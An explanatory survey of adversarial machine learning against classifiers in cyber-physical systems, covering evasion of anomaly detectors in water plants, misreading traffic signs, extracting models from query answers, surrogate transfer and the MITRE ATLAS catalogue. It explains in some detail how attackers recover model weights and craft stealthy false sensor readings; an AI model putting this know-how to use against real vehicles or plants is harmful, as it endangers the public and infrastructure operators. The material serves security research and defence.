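# Adversarial Attacks on Machine-Learning Classifiers in Cyber-Physical Systems, and How Attackers Study the Model First

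## Classifiers in physical systems and what an attacker can know about them

A cyber-physical system uses software to read sensors and control physical equipment. Examples include cars, drones, water plants, power grids and many medical devices. A growing number of these systems contain a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category such as "stop sign" or "plant under attack". A training procedure fits the model's rules to examples, and the model then applies those rules to inputs that nobody has checked beforehand. Adversarial machine learning studies what happens when somebody chooses those inputs, or the training examples, to make the model err.

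*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field's founding work to 2004, earlier than many accounts suggest. That year, researchers got past spam filters by changing a few words in an email. Interest rose sharply around 2014, when Szegedy and others showed that changes too small to notice could make deep neural networks mislabel images. Errors can do more harm in a cyber-physical system than in a spam filter, because the model's output may reach an engine, a pump or an operator who must decide whether to shut a plant down.

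### From a reading to an action

The first example is a car that reads speed signs. A camera behind the windscreen records the road, and an object detector (a classifier that also locates what it labels) finds the sign and assigns it to a category, such as "50 km/h". Public rules govern what the car does next. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, requires the car to turn a numerical sign into a "perceived speed limit" within two seconds of passing it. The car then either warns a driver who exceeds that limit or tries to hold the speed down. A car that controls its speed must begin to do so within 1.5 seconds, chiefly by reducing engine power, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. If the classifier mistakes a 50 sign for an 80 while the car is travelling at 65, the car neither warns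 the driver nor slows down. If it mistakes an 80 sign for a 50 at the same speed, a car that controls its speed reduces power for no reason the driver can see.

The regulation requires the system to give the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a real-world drive, for undamaged signs in clear conditions. In the recitals, the European Commission concedes that signs may be vandalised or manipulated, and it leaves responsibility with the driver. It also states that a real numerical sign should take precedence over any other information in the car. A correct map may therefore protect less against a misread sign than one would expect, at least in a design that follows this principle closely. Sign reading is common outside Europe too. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found direct evidence of camera-based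 sign reading at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

More automated cars have a longer chain. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, describes the chain's usual parts. Perception finds and tracks objects, localization places the car on the road, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path. Controllers then steer, accelerate and brake.

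In a water plant, the classifier is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal sensor behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. A sensor measures the level in a tank and reports it to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps. The controller passes the reading to a supervisory system, usually called SCADA, which gathers data from the whole plant for its operators. The detector monitors this data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely studied type, in which a neural network trained only on normal operation tries to reproduce the current readings of all n sensors. If d₁ to dₙ are the differences between the actual and the reproduced readings, the detector computes the mean squared error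 (d₁² + … + dₙ²)/n and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, two sensors with differences of 0.1 and 0.3 give an error of 0.05, which exceeds a threshold of 0.02. In the design the paper examines, the threshold lies just above 99.5% of the errors seen in training, and the detector averages over several time steps so that a single odd reading does not set off an alarm.

The classifier's output directly affects how the car behaves, while the plant's detector only raises alarms. If the detector fails to raise one, harm follows only if something else has already disturbed the water.

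### Evasion, poisoning, jamming and intrusion

An evasion attack alters the inputs to a deployed model without changing its training data. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is deliberate and usually limited in size or extent. If f(x) is the category the model assigns to input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, within the limit, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). To evade the plant's detector, the attacker looks for altered readings that change its output from "under attack" to "safe".

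The US standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker inserts or modifies training samples or tampers with the model itself, and evasion in the deployment stage. Poisoning therefore makes a model faulty before deployment, while evasion leaves the model as its maker intended.

Jamming or blinding a sensor removes its reading or obscures it. Under the European speed rules, a car that detects an obscured sensor must light a failure warning, but an altered sign leaves the camera working, so a check of the sensor finds nothing wrong. The line between attacking a sensor and fooling a model is not always clear, since Shen and colleagues count laser light aimed at a sensor among the physical means of attacking a perception model. It helps to ask whether the attacker wants no usable reading or a usable one that the model gets wrong.

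Ordinary network intrusion does not require a learned model. *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ko and colleagues, 2023) recounts the Maroochy Shire case in Australia, in which a former employee used a stolen radio unit to send commands to 46 sewage pumping stations, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity. In a plant, though, evasion generally requires an intrusion first. The attacker whom Erba and colleagues model already has access to the industrial network and can change some of the readings on their way to the detector, so keeping that attacker out also prevents the evasion.

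### Goal, knowledge and capability

Researchers describe an attacker under these three headings. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, the attacker's goal may be to evade the model while the system otherwise works normally, to make the system useless to its legitimate users, or to obtain private information about the model or its data. A goal can also be narrow or broad. Making a car misread a particular sign as another specific sign is harder than making it misread the sign in any way.

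The same scheme divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the quantities the model takes in, such as pixels or tank levels), the learning algorithm, and the parameters (the numbers fixed by training). A white-box attacker knows all four. Researchers assume this mainly to find the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows some of them, typically the features and the kind of algorithm. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the model's internals, but Biggio and Roli object to treating this as no knowledge at all. Anyone attacking a road-sign classifier, for example, knows that it takes in images of roads and learned from pictures of signs.

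Beyond this, usage is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues surveyed evasion attacks in cyber-physical systems and found no unified definition of grey-box and black-box attacks. Under their own definition, a black-box attacker may have the entire training set.

| Label and source | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, Biggio and Roli | Known | Known | Known | Known |
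| Grey-box (typical), Biggio and Roli | Similar data collected | Known | Known | Estimated |
| Black-box, Biggio and Roli | General idea | General idea | Guessed | Unknown |
| Black-box, Erba and colleagues | Recorded from the plant's traffic | All or some sensors | Only that it is deep learning | Unknown |
| Black-box, survey by Wang and colleagues | All or part | All or part | Unknown | Unknown |

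Calling an attack "black-box" therefore gives little indication of how hard it would be. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) classes nearly every attack it reviewed as black-box, on the grounds that the attackers had no prior knowledge of the system. The term may describe someone who has never seen a car's software, but it can also describe someone who has recorded weeks of sensor traffic in a plant.

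Model reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target model before an attack, from documents, observation, queries or the device itself. A query is an input submitted to a model to observe its answer. With enough answers, or with access to the hardware, an attacker may attempt model extraction, which recovers the parameters or builds a working copy. A surrogate model is one the attacker holds and uses in place of the target. It can be an extracted copy or an unrelated public model that does the same job. The attacker then relies on transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model also fools another. Wang, Xie and colleagues chose transfer for their tests on commercial cars because makers keep the software closed and no general method exists for reverse-engineering it. Erba and colleagues rule out queries for their black-box attacker because each query to a live anomaly detector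 might raise the alarm the attacker wants to avoid.

Capability is what the attacker can change, whether during training or use, and the constraints on each change. One of Erba and colleagues' attackers can read and rewrite every sensor value in the plant. Another can read everything but alter only what one substation sends, and the weakest can neither read nor alter anything beyond that substation.

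### How a physical system differs from an image file

Researchers developed much of the theory on images, where the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly and take as long as needed. They limit the largest change to any pixel, the overall distance between the original and altered images, or the number of pixels changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) argues that such limits mean much less in an industrial network, where the number of channels the attacker has compromised is what matters. An attacker who controls the channel for one tank reading may easily change that reading by a large amount, yet be unable to change a neighbouring one at all.

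The readings must also agree with physics. Water flowing into a tank raises its level, and a pump that is off has no speed. A detector trained on the whole plant learns these relations, so it can flag a false value that would look normal on its own. An attacker can also exploit them, because the value a detector predicts for one sensor depends on the readings of related sensors. In an example from Wang, Ko and colleagues, a tank's level differs from the predicted level by 10 cm, which exceeds the alarm threshold of 5 cm. Changing the reading of a correlated sensor reduces the difference to 3 cm, so the alarm does not sound. To find such a change, the attacker must know the process as well as the model. In an experiment that gave the attacker perfect knowledge of both, Zizzo and colleagues found that knowing how the plant evolves was crucial to staying hidden.

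An attacker who alters live readings must produce each false value before the next sample is due. The difficulty varies considerably between systems, since one test plant in Erba and colleagues' study reports every second, while their simulated water network reports every 15 minutes. Wang, Ko and colleagues expect attacks to fail often where devices exchange messages rapidly, because intercepting and replacing a message takes time. In such systems, the attacker must do most of the work offline, which requires a faithful copy of the target.

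A camera has its own limits and captures a sign at changing distances and angles and in changing light, so a perturbation that works in one frame may fail in the next. Zizzo and colleagues point out that a human operator watching a screen may also easily notice a change large enough to deceive a detector, though events in a power grid can happen faster than people can react.

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that any attack on a car has to cross. The first is between a change in the world, such as a sticker, and the change in the pixels that the model receives. The second is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour, which is why it matters how an attack is measured.

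### Four measures that are easily confused

The misclassification rate is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong, for any reason. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted, and it cannot be interpreted without knowing what counts as an attempt. Recall is the share of real attacks or events that a detector catches. A system-level effect is a change in what the whole machine does, rather than an error in one model's output.

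Misclassification rate, attack success rate and system-level effect can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A car's camera takes 40 frames as the car approaches a stop sign. The classifier misreads 2 frames (5%) when the sign is clean and 28 (70%), including the same 2, when it is altered. If each of the 38 frames it read correctly with the clean sign counts as an attempt, the attack succeeded in 26, or 68%. The 12 frames it still reads correctly come just before the car must brake, so the car detects the sign and stops. Over ten such approaches, the car stops every time, so the system-level effect is zero. The attack success rate is also zero if each approach, rather than each frame, counts as an attempt.

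Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed altered stop signs from earlier work, filmed them from the driving lane and measured how often four object detectors missed them at each distance. They then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The strongest attack succeeded 71.2% of the time against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, because the attacks were weakest close to the sign and the tracker always registered it in time for the car to brake. However, an attack redesigned to account for the whole vehicle raised the rate of violations by around 70%. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks* reports a lack of research into why only some model errors cause vehicle failures.

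For an anomaly detector, the misclassification rate can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a plant records 1,000 time steps, of which 20 fall during an attack. A detector that catches all 20 and raises 10 false alarms misclassifies 1% of the steps. If an evasion attack hides all 20, the misclassification rate rises only to 3%, while recall drops from 100% to zero. Recall counted by time step can also mislead, because a low value may still mean that the attack was noticed. If an attack lasts 100 steps, a recall of 10% means ten alarms, and one may be enough for an attentive operator.

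### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish what is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but not whether a given car or plant meets them. Experiments on recorded data can measure how often a model errs over many cases with little effort, but the recording does not react to the model's output. A real tank would keep filling and a real operator might step in, which is why Zizzo and colleagues left the operator out of their experiment. *AD²* (2026) makes the same distinction for driving. Open-loop evaluation compares a model's output with a recorded drive. Only a closed-loop test, in which the machine acts on the model's output and so changes what its sensors detect next, can reveal a system-level effect.

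Closed-loop tests may run in simulation, on real hardware with simulated surroundings, or on a road. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues for treating these as separate kinds of evidence, since long physical tests expose delays, worn sensors and human interventions that short simulations can hide. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. Controlled physical trials on a model that researchers can inspect can show that a perturbation still works across changes in distance and weather, and why it works. Tests on commercial products can show whether it works against a manufacturer's full design, but the researchers often cannot see the cause of a failure. Incident records can prove that something has happened outside a laboratory, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a successful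 evasion may not trigger an alarm. Surveys report what practitioners believe and do.

A model that copes with random noise may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the model's defence. This is true even of a model that has undergone adversarial training, in which engineers train it on perturbed inputs with correct labels so that it resists them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within stated limits changes the output. The proof covers adaptive attacks within those limits, but whether a sticker on a real sign stays within them has to be measured.

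## What theory says about learning a hidden model and changing its answer

A linear classifier is the simplest model in which small changes can flip an answer. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks a category by whether the total is positive. With features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the total is s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by at most e. Raising a feature by e changes the score by e times its weight. The attacker can raise the score most by adding e to each feature with a positive weight and subtracting e from each feature with a negative weight. This raises the score by e(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and the opposite changes lower it by the same amount. With 100 features, weights of size 0.1 and e = 0.05, each feature contributes 0.005 and the total shift is 0.5, which is enough to change the category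 of an input with a score of 0.3 but not one with a score of 0.8.

If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.05, a tenth of what the attacker achieves. The gap widens with more features, because the attacker's shift grows in proportion to their number, while the random shift grows only with its square root. This is one reason images, which have many thousands of pixels, are easy to attack. An attacker in a plant who controls only 5 of the 100 features can shift the score by 0.025 under the same limit, and would have to change each of the five by 1 to shift it by 0.5.

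Many deep networks are linear only in pieces. They pass inputs through layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and then applies an activation function. This is very often the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero, switching the neuron off. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) includes a lemma showing that the network behaves like a linear score as long as no neuron switches on or off. Within such a region of inputs, the formula above holds exactly, using that region's weights. Once a change to the input switches a neuron, the weights change too, and the formula gives only an estimate. Even the paper's toy example, with two inputs and five hidden neurons, has 18 regions.

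A linear approximation can help an attacker even though networks with smooth activation functions are never exactly linear. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) attacked such networks by treating them as linear over small ranges, then checked each result against the real network in case the approximation had failed. The linear account explains how small changes can add up to a large one, but the size of change that a particular network will tolerate must be measured or proved.

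### What a model's answers give away

An attacker needs the weights, or at least their signs, to choose which way to change each feature. A manufacturer can keep the weights secret, but the model's answers depend on them, so an attacker may be able to infer them from enough answers.

In 2005, Lowd and Meek devised algorithms for reverse-engineering linear classifiers and applied them to spam filtering, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues recount. Labels alone can be enough because the boundary between the two categories is flat. Inputs at which the label switches lie on that boundary, and enough of them fix its position. The overall scale of the weights stays unknown, but an attacker who only wants to change the label doesn't need it.

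An attacker can learn much more from each query if the model also reports its confidence. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services that let customers train a model in the cloud and then query it. For logistic regression, a common linear model, the reported confidence is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so anyone who sees p can calculate the score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, and n + 1 random queries are very likely to determine them all, which means 101 queries for the 100-feature model above.

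The researchers tried this on Amazon's service, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. Without the confidence values, they could still build copies of several types of model that agreed with the originals on over 99% of the input space, but some of these copies took up to 100 times as many queries.

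Neural networks have far more unknowns, and no simple set of linear equations determines them. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line through the inputs, the output follows straight segments joined by bends. Each bend marks a point where a neuron switches on or off, and its sharpness in different directions carries information about that neuron's weights. Once the first layer is known, the same method applies to the next. The attack recovered a digit-recognition network of about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input.

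Learning a hidden model has been compared to breaking a cipher. Cryptographers spent decades learning to design ciphers that keep their key secret from an attacker who can choose the inputs, while designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and do not consider such attacks. By that comparison, it would be surprising if networks did not leak information about themselves.

For several years, however, practical recovery stalled at the third hidden layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced this partly to equations with too little information and partly to bends from deeper layers that earlier methods had attributed to the wrong layer. After correcting for both, they recovered networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. Each layer had only eight neurons, and recovery took about 300 million queries for a network trained on digits and over 900 million for one trained on small colour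 photographs. They obtained more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but about a quarter of the inputs they sampled relied on at least one missing weight. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the complete attack stopped at the seventh layer.

Recovery from labels alone is harder still. A label from K categories carries at most log₂ K bits, as Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) note in *Extraction meets Distillation*, so a classifier that distinguishes 32 kinds of sign reveals at most five bits per answer. Researchers had shown earlier that label-only recovery could run in polynomial time, with effort growing as a fixed power of the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) qualifies that claim. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, because the attacker has to observe it switching off, and this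 becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper.

### What the results assume, and what a sealed device allows

| Result | Answer to each query | Precision | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | Label | No numbers returned | Linear classifier |
| Tramèr and colleagues, equation solving | Confidence values | High-precision confidence values | Logistic regression with n features, n + 1 queries |
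| Carlini and colleagues | Complete numerical output | 64-bit arithmetic | About 100,000 parameters with one hidden layer, or about 1,000 with three |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | Complete numerical output | 64-bit arithmetic | Eight hidden layers of eight neurons each |

All four let the attacker choose the inputs, and the two results on neural networks also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a known architecture for small convolutional networks, the type most used for images. They worked out the architecture from the same queries that reveal the parameters. They succeeded on every network they tested, each with two or three convolutional layers, whether they saw numerical outputs or only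 labels. Their attacker could still feed in any input.

Limited numerical precision is a firmer obstacle. An attacker finds a bend by comparing outputs for nearly identical inputs, and rounding errors inside the network can be larger than the difference between those outputs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that query-based recovery does not apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional models that use 16-bit arithmetic. Rounding only the final answer protects a model much less. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an adaptive attack that gets around such rounding by comparing inputs that are further apart.

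The assumption that attackers can choose inputs freely is the one that most clearly fails for a camera. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the attacker supplies the feature values, from indirect queries, in which the attacker supplies an object and a possibly unknown extraction step turns it into features. Somebody who holds up a sign in front of a car can make only indirect queries, because the lens, the light and the image processing also affect the pixels. Two frames of the same sign will differ slightly, so a tiny change in the output may come from the scene rather than from a neuron switching. The eight-layer experiments searched input values from −1,000 to 1,000, a range no camera's pixels cover, while Carlini and colleagues measured agreement on inputs between 0 and 1.

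The answers also reveal little about the model. A driver sees a speed limit on the dashboard, not the numbers from the network's last layer, and the car may have combined several frames before showing it. Querying is also slow. If an attacker could present a new sign every ten seconds and read the result each time, three million queries would take almost a year of nonstop work. In a plant that reports once a second, 300 million queries would take more than nine years. An attacker who owns the same device and can open it is not limited to its answers. The next section covers extraction from real hardware.

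An attacker does not always need an exact copy of a classifier to evade it. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, assumed an attacker who sees only whether the classifier accepts or rejects each input, and who uses those responses to find more inputs it will accept or to train a surrogate. On ten datasets, classifiers with over 90% accuracy accepted more than 95% of the resulting attack inputs on average. But the attacker knew the number, type and range of the features, and could submit a fixed number of probes unnoticed. Erba and colleagues ruled out such probing in a plant, where a probe may itself raise the alarm. The experiment also counted any malicious input that got through as a success, whereas an intruder in a water plant needs false readings that hide a particular disturbance as it happens.

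### Transfer from a surrogate

Under the linear account, a perturbation can transfer from a surrogate to the target because two models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar weights. A change that pushes one model's score in the wrong direction will therefore often push the other's the same way. Another explanation is that independently trained models can learn to use the same faint regularity in the data. Photographs of two kinds of object, for example, may differ in a way that helps to separate them but that no person would rely on. Altering that regularity then misleads both models. The two explanations are compatible, but neither predicts how often transfer will occur between two given models.

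In the 100-feature example, a perturbation can quickly lose its effect when the surrogate differs from the target. Suppose both models have weights of size 0.1, with signs that agree on 75 features and differ on the other 25. A perturbation chosen for the surrogate shifts the surrogate's score by the full 0.5. It shifts the target's score by only 0.25, because 75 features move that score in the intended direction and 25 move it the opposite way. An input with a score of 0.3 on both models therefore changes category on the surrogate but not on the target. If the signs agree on only half the features, the target's score does not change.

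The attacker cannot easily tell which of these situations applies. A surrogate may give the same answers as the target on ordinary inputs and still place the boundary elsewhere, and evasion depends on the boundary. Some differences in parameters are harmless, since reordering the neurons in a layer, for instance, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But in experiments by Biswas and colleagues, some reconstructed networks agreed closely with the original's labels even though the method had recovered the neurons' signs less accurately. Their copies of two networks trained on colour photographs agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs, even though the researchers had used internal information that a real attacker would lack.

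Transfer is therefore an unreliable substitute for queries. By querying the target, an attacker can observe how it responds. An attacker who has only tested a perturbation on a surrogate must predict the target's response, and can check that prediction only by trying the perturbation on the target, where a failure may be visible. A later section gives measured rates on commercial cars.

### Physical limits on the change

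The linear formula assumes that the attacker can change every feature independently, but physical relations often prevent this. Suppose that two flow readings must rise and fall together by the same amount, and that their weights in the model are 0.1 and −0.1. Any change that respects the relation leaves the score unchanged, because the effects of the two readings cancel. If both weights were 0.1, the relation would not hinder an attacker who wants to raise the score, since the attacker would raise both readings anyway. How much a physical limit protects the model depends on whether it blocks changes in the directions to which the model is sensitive.

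*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) measured how a constraint on sensor readings affects attacks, using recorded data from a water treatment plant and a water distribution plant. It counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the altered readings and the readings still satisfied a constraint typical of normal operation. Under the same limit on perturbation size, a standard method that ignores constraints succeeded on 32.8% of inputs from the treatment plant and 1.0% from the distribution plant, while a method that accounts for the constraint from the start succeeded on 91.2% and 25.6%. The constraint thus stopped most attacks that ignored it in both plants, but most attacks that accounted for it still succeeded in the treatment plant.

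These figures are for a white-box attacker who can alter the features directly, and the constraint was weak. The researchers found a linear combination of readings that stays close to zero in normal data and required the altered readings to keep it small, rather than deriving a constraint from the physics of pumps and tanks. Readings can pass that test and still be impossible in a real plant, so the success rates may be too high for an attacker who faces every physical relation at once. When the researchers looked for a single change that would fit many inputs, they started from normal readings, so a success was a false alarm rather than a concealed attack. That single change worked on 49.6% of unseen inputs from the treatment plant and 12.2% from the distribution plant.

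### What the hardness result protects against

Physical relations and detectors might restrict the attacker so much that finding a good attack takes too much computation. Ghafouri and colleagues prove a result that seems to support this. They consider a system in which a separate model predicts each monitored sensor's reading from the other sensors' readings and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The attacker can alter up to a fixed number of sensors and wants to push one critical reading, such as a reactor's temperature, as far as possible from its true value. A controller that receives a false low temperature will keep heating the reactor. But the attacker must avoid triggering an alarm on any monitored sensor, and a false value for one sensor can make another look suspicious.

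Finding the best such attack is NP-hard, which means no method can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts with a well-known hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked, and builds a system of sensors and detectors in which the best attack would reveal the answer. The proof requires each detector to count altered sensors and check whether any two of them are linked.

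No engineer would train a detector like that. If P differs from NP, the result means that no fast method can always find the best stealthy attack against every conceivable detector. It does not show that ordinary detectors are hard to attack, and a good attack is usually enough for an attacker. NP-hardness also describes how effort grows with problem size, and a single plant may be small enough for standard optimisation software to find the best attack.

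The same paper shows that this hardness gives little protection. In experiments on a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements, five of them from critical sensors, the researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the plant and the detectors. They found effective stealthy attacks on detectors based on linear regression, on neural networks and on a combination of the two. The neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression did, yet they tended to let larger false readings go unnoticed. The hardness result may even be a bigger problem for the defender, who would like to compute the worst possible attack to learn how much damage a detector allows. Lower thresholds limit that damage but cause more false alarms, and the paper proposes a way to set them.

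### When the effect depends on what happens next

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that considering only one model and one answer, as this section has so far, is too narrow for a machine that moves between states. Their example is a simplified car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing or parking. It relies on different models in different states, such as a kerb detector when parking and a lane detector on a motorway.

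Suppose the car is keeping its lane and an attacker wants it to stop. It may next enter the decelerating state or the parking state, and either can lead to a stop. The better choice for the attacker depends on how easily the models used in those two states can be fooled. If deceleration relies on engine data and parking on satellite positioning, the weaknesses of those models affect the attacker's best choice in the lane-keeping state, even though the car uses neither source there.

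The car's ordinary behaviour also affects whether an attack succeeds. A cautious car that detects a false obstacle slows down and may stop, while one tuned to keep moving may drive round it. An attacker who wants the car to slow down or stop would succeed only against the first, even though both cars make the same perception error. Two manufacturers could therefore use the same camera and classifier but face different risks because their planning software differs.

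Choi and colleagues present their mathematical argument, which uses a car as an example, as work in progress. They assume the attacker knows the whole state machine, the car's usual behaviour and the probability of fooling the models in each state. They also assume that each attempt either produces the intended action or changes nothing, whereas a real attack might cause some other action. They leave open how a designer might rearrange the states so that fooling one model does less harm.

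## Documented ways of studying a deployed model

A white-box attacker knows every parameter of a model, and Choi and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows a car's whole state machine. In practice, someone has to obtain this knowledge, and public sources document seven ways to do it: reading papers and manuals, collecting public models and datasets, buying the same product, querying the model, recording sensor traffic, reading a model stored on a device, and measuring a chip's power use or emissions. These methods yield very different amounts of information. A manual may reveal only that a car has a camera for reading signs, while a model file can contain every parameter.

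Engineers also rank threats partly by how much an attacker must learn. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) explain that under the automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434, an attack's feasibility rating depends on the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system and window of opportunity. They object that much of the earlier work on stealthy attacks implicitly assumes an attacker who rates highly on all three.

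### The vocabulary of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It organises attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (the means of achieving it).

Three of the tactics matter most here. Reconnaissance is gathering information about an AI system, for instance from a company's published research, to plan later operations. AI Model Access is gaining some level of access to the model, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where its sensors collect data. By that definition, a person standing beside a road has limited access to the models in passing cars. AI Attack Staging is preparing the attack, for example by training a surrogate (MITRE's term is "proxy model") or crafting inputs to fool the target. Attackers can do some of this work offline, which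 makes it hard to prevent.

Model reconnaissance is broader than MITRE's Reconnaissance, since it includes querying the model and examining the device. MITRE treats copying a model from its outputs as a form of exfiltration, the theft of data from a target.

Each technique has a maturity label based on the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels. A "feasible" technique has worked in research. A "demonstrated" technique has worked in a red-team exercise, where authorised testers act as attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. A "realized" technique has been used by an attacker in a real incident. The labels below come from the July 2026 release and may change quickly, because MITRE (2026) now releases the catalogue monthly.

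| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Reads papers and technical documents | Demonstrated |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Reads what the maker publishes | Demonstrated |
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Obtains public models, data or software | Realized |
| Create Proxy AI Model | Trains or downloads a surrogate | Demonstrated |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | Reaches the model by using a product that contains it | Realized |
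| AI Model Inference API Access | Sends queries through a software interface | Realized |
| Extract AI Model | Builds a copy from the answers | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access | Changes what the sensors pick up | Demonstrated |
| AI Artifact Collection | Gathers models, datasets or telemetry from the target | Realized |
| Full AI Model Access | Obtains the architecture, parameters and categories | Demonstrated |

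The labels cover all kinds of AI, so "realized" beside Extract AI Model means that someone has copied a model in a real incident, but the model could have been a chatbot rather than part of a car. Physical Environment Access is labeled only "demonstrated", as is the technique that covers printed stickers, disguises and light sources.

A technique's label can also depend on the attacker's purpose. MITRE describes Extract AI Model and Train Proxy via Replication in almost the same words. In both, the attacker queries a model repeatedly and trains a copy on the answers. Extract AI Model is mainly a way to steal intellectual property and is labeled "realized", while Train Proxy via Replication prepares a further attack and is labeled only "demonstrated". The "demonstrated" label is more relevant to evasion in a physical system.

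### Papers, manuals and public models

Reading published material requires no access to the target, and the maker is unlikely to notice it. The information gained is mostly general. MITRE points out that organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it on their own data, so an attacker may learn from a paper by a company's engineers which architecture to choose for a surrogate, but the paper will rarely contain the model's parameters.

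In their study of traffic signs, Wang and colleagues searched car makers' websites and vehicle manuals for evidence of sign-reading cameras. Such documents can show that a car has the function, but not which network performs it. They found no direct evidence for two of the 15 brands, which could mean that those cars lacked the function or that the documents did not mention it.

Informal sources can also show how a deployed model is used. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of drones that use a camera to follow a person, relied partly on owners' forums and product news to establish that consumer drones usually follow from within 20 metres. An attacker can therefore learn a tracking model's normal operating distance without access to a drone.

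Attackers can experiment on public models and datasets. These are most useful when they include part of the deployed model, because the attacker can then work on it directly. Otherwise, the attacker has a surrogate that may not resemble the target. Xie and colleagues found that a pattern designed for one open-source tracker usually had much less effect on another. Downloading may leave a trace, since a company that hosts its own files can see some information about who downloaded them.

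There is therefore strong evidence that people can obtain such material, but usually none that it describes a particular deployed model. MITRE's labels are a similar, minor reason for caution. MITRE labels Acquire Public AI Artifacts "realized" as a whole, but labels each of its three subdivisions, including the ones for datasets and models, only "demonstrated".

### Buying the product and asking it questions

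A buyer can test a product in private for as long as necessary. MITRE notes that owning the hardware gives an attacker complete control of the environment and that such devices can be hard to trace. It adds that an attacker may check an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model. Findings from one car or drone may therefore apply to thousands of others, at least until the maker changes the software.

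Ordinary use of a deployed system can reveal a good deal about how it behaves. The remote controller of the DJI Mini 4 Pro, one of the drones that Xie and colleagues tested, displays the box that the tracking model draws around the person it is following. Anyone who owns this drone can therefore watch part of the model's output during a flight. The researchers recorded the screen to confirm that a shrinking box caused the drone to move closer. Wang and colleagues tested whole vehicles and found that many commercial systems remember a sign until the car has passed it, which they could not have learned from public sign classifiers alone.

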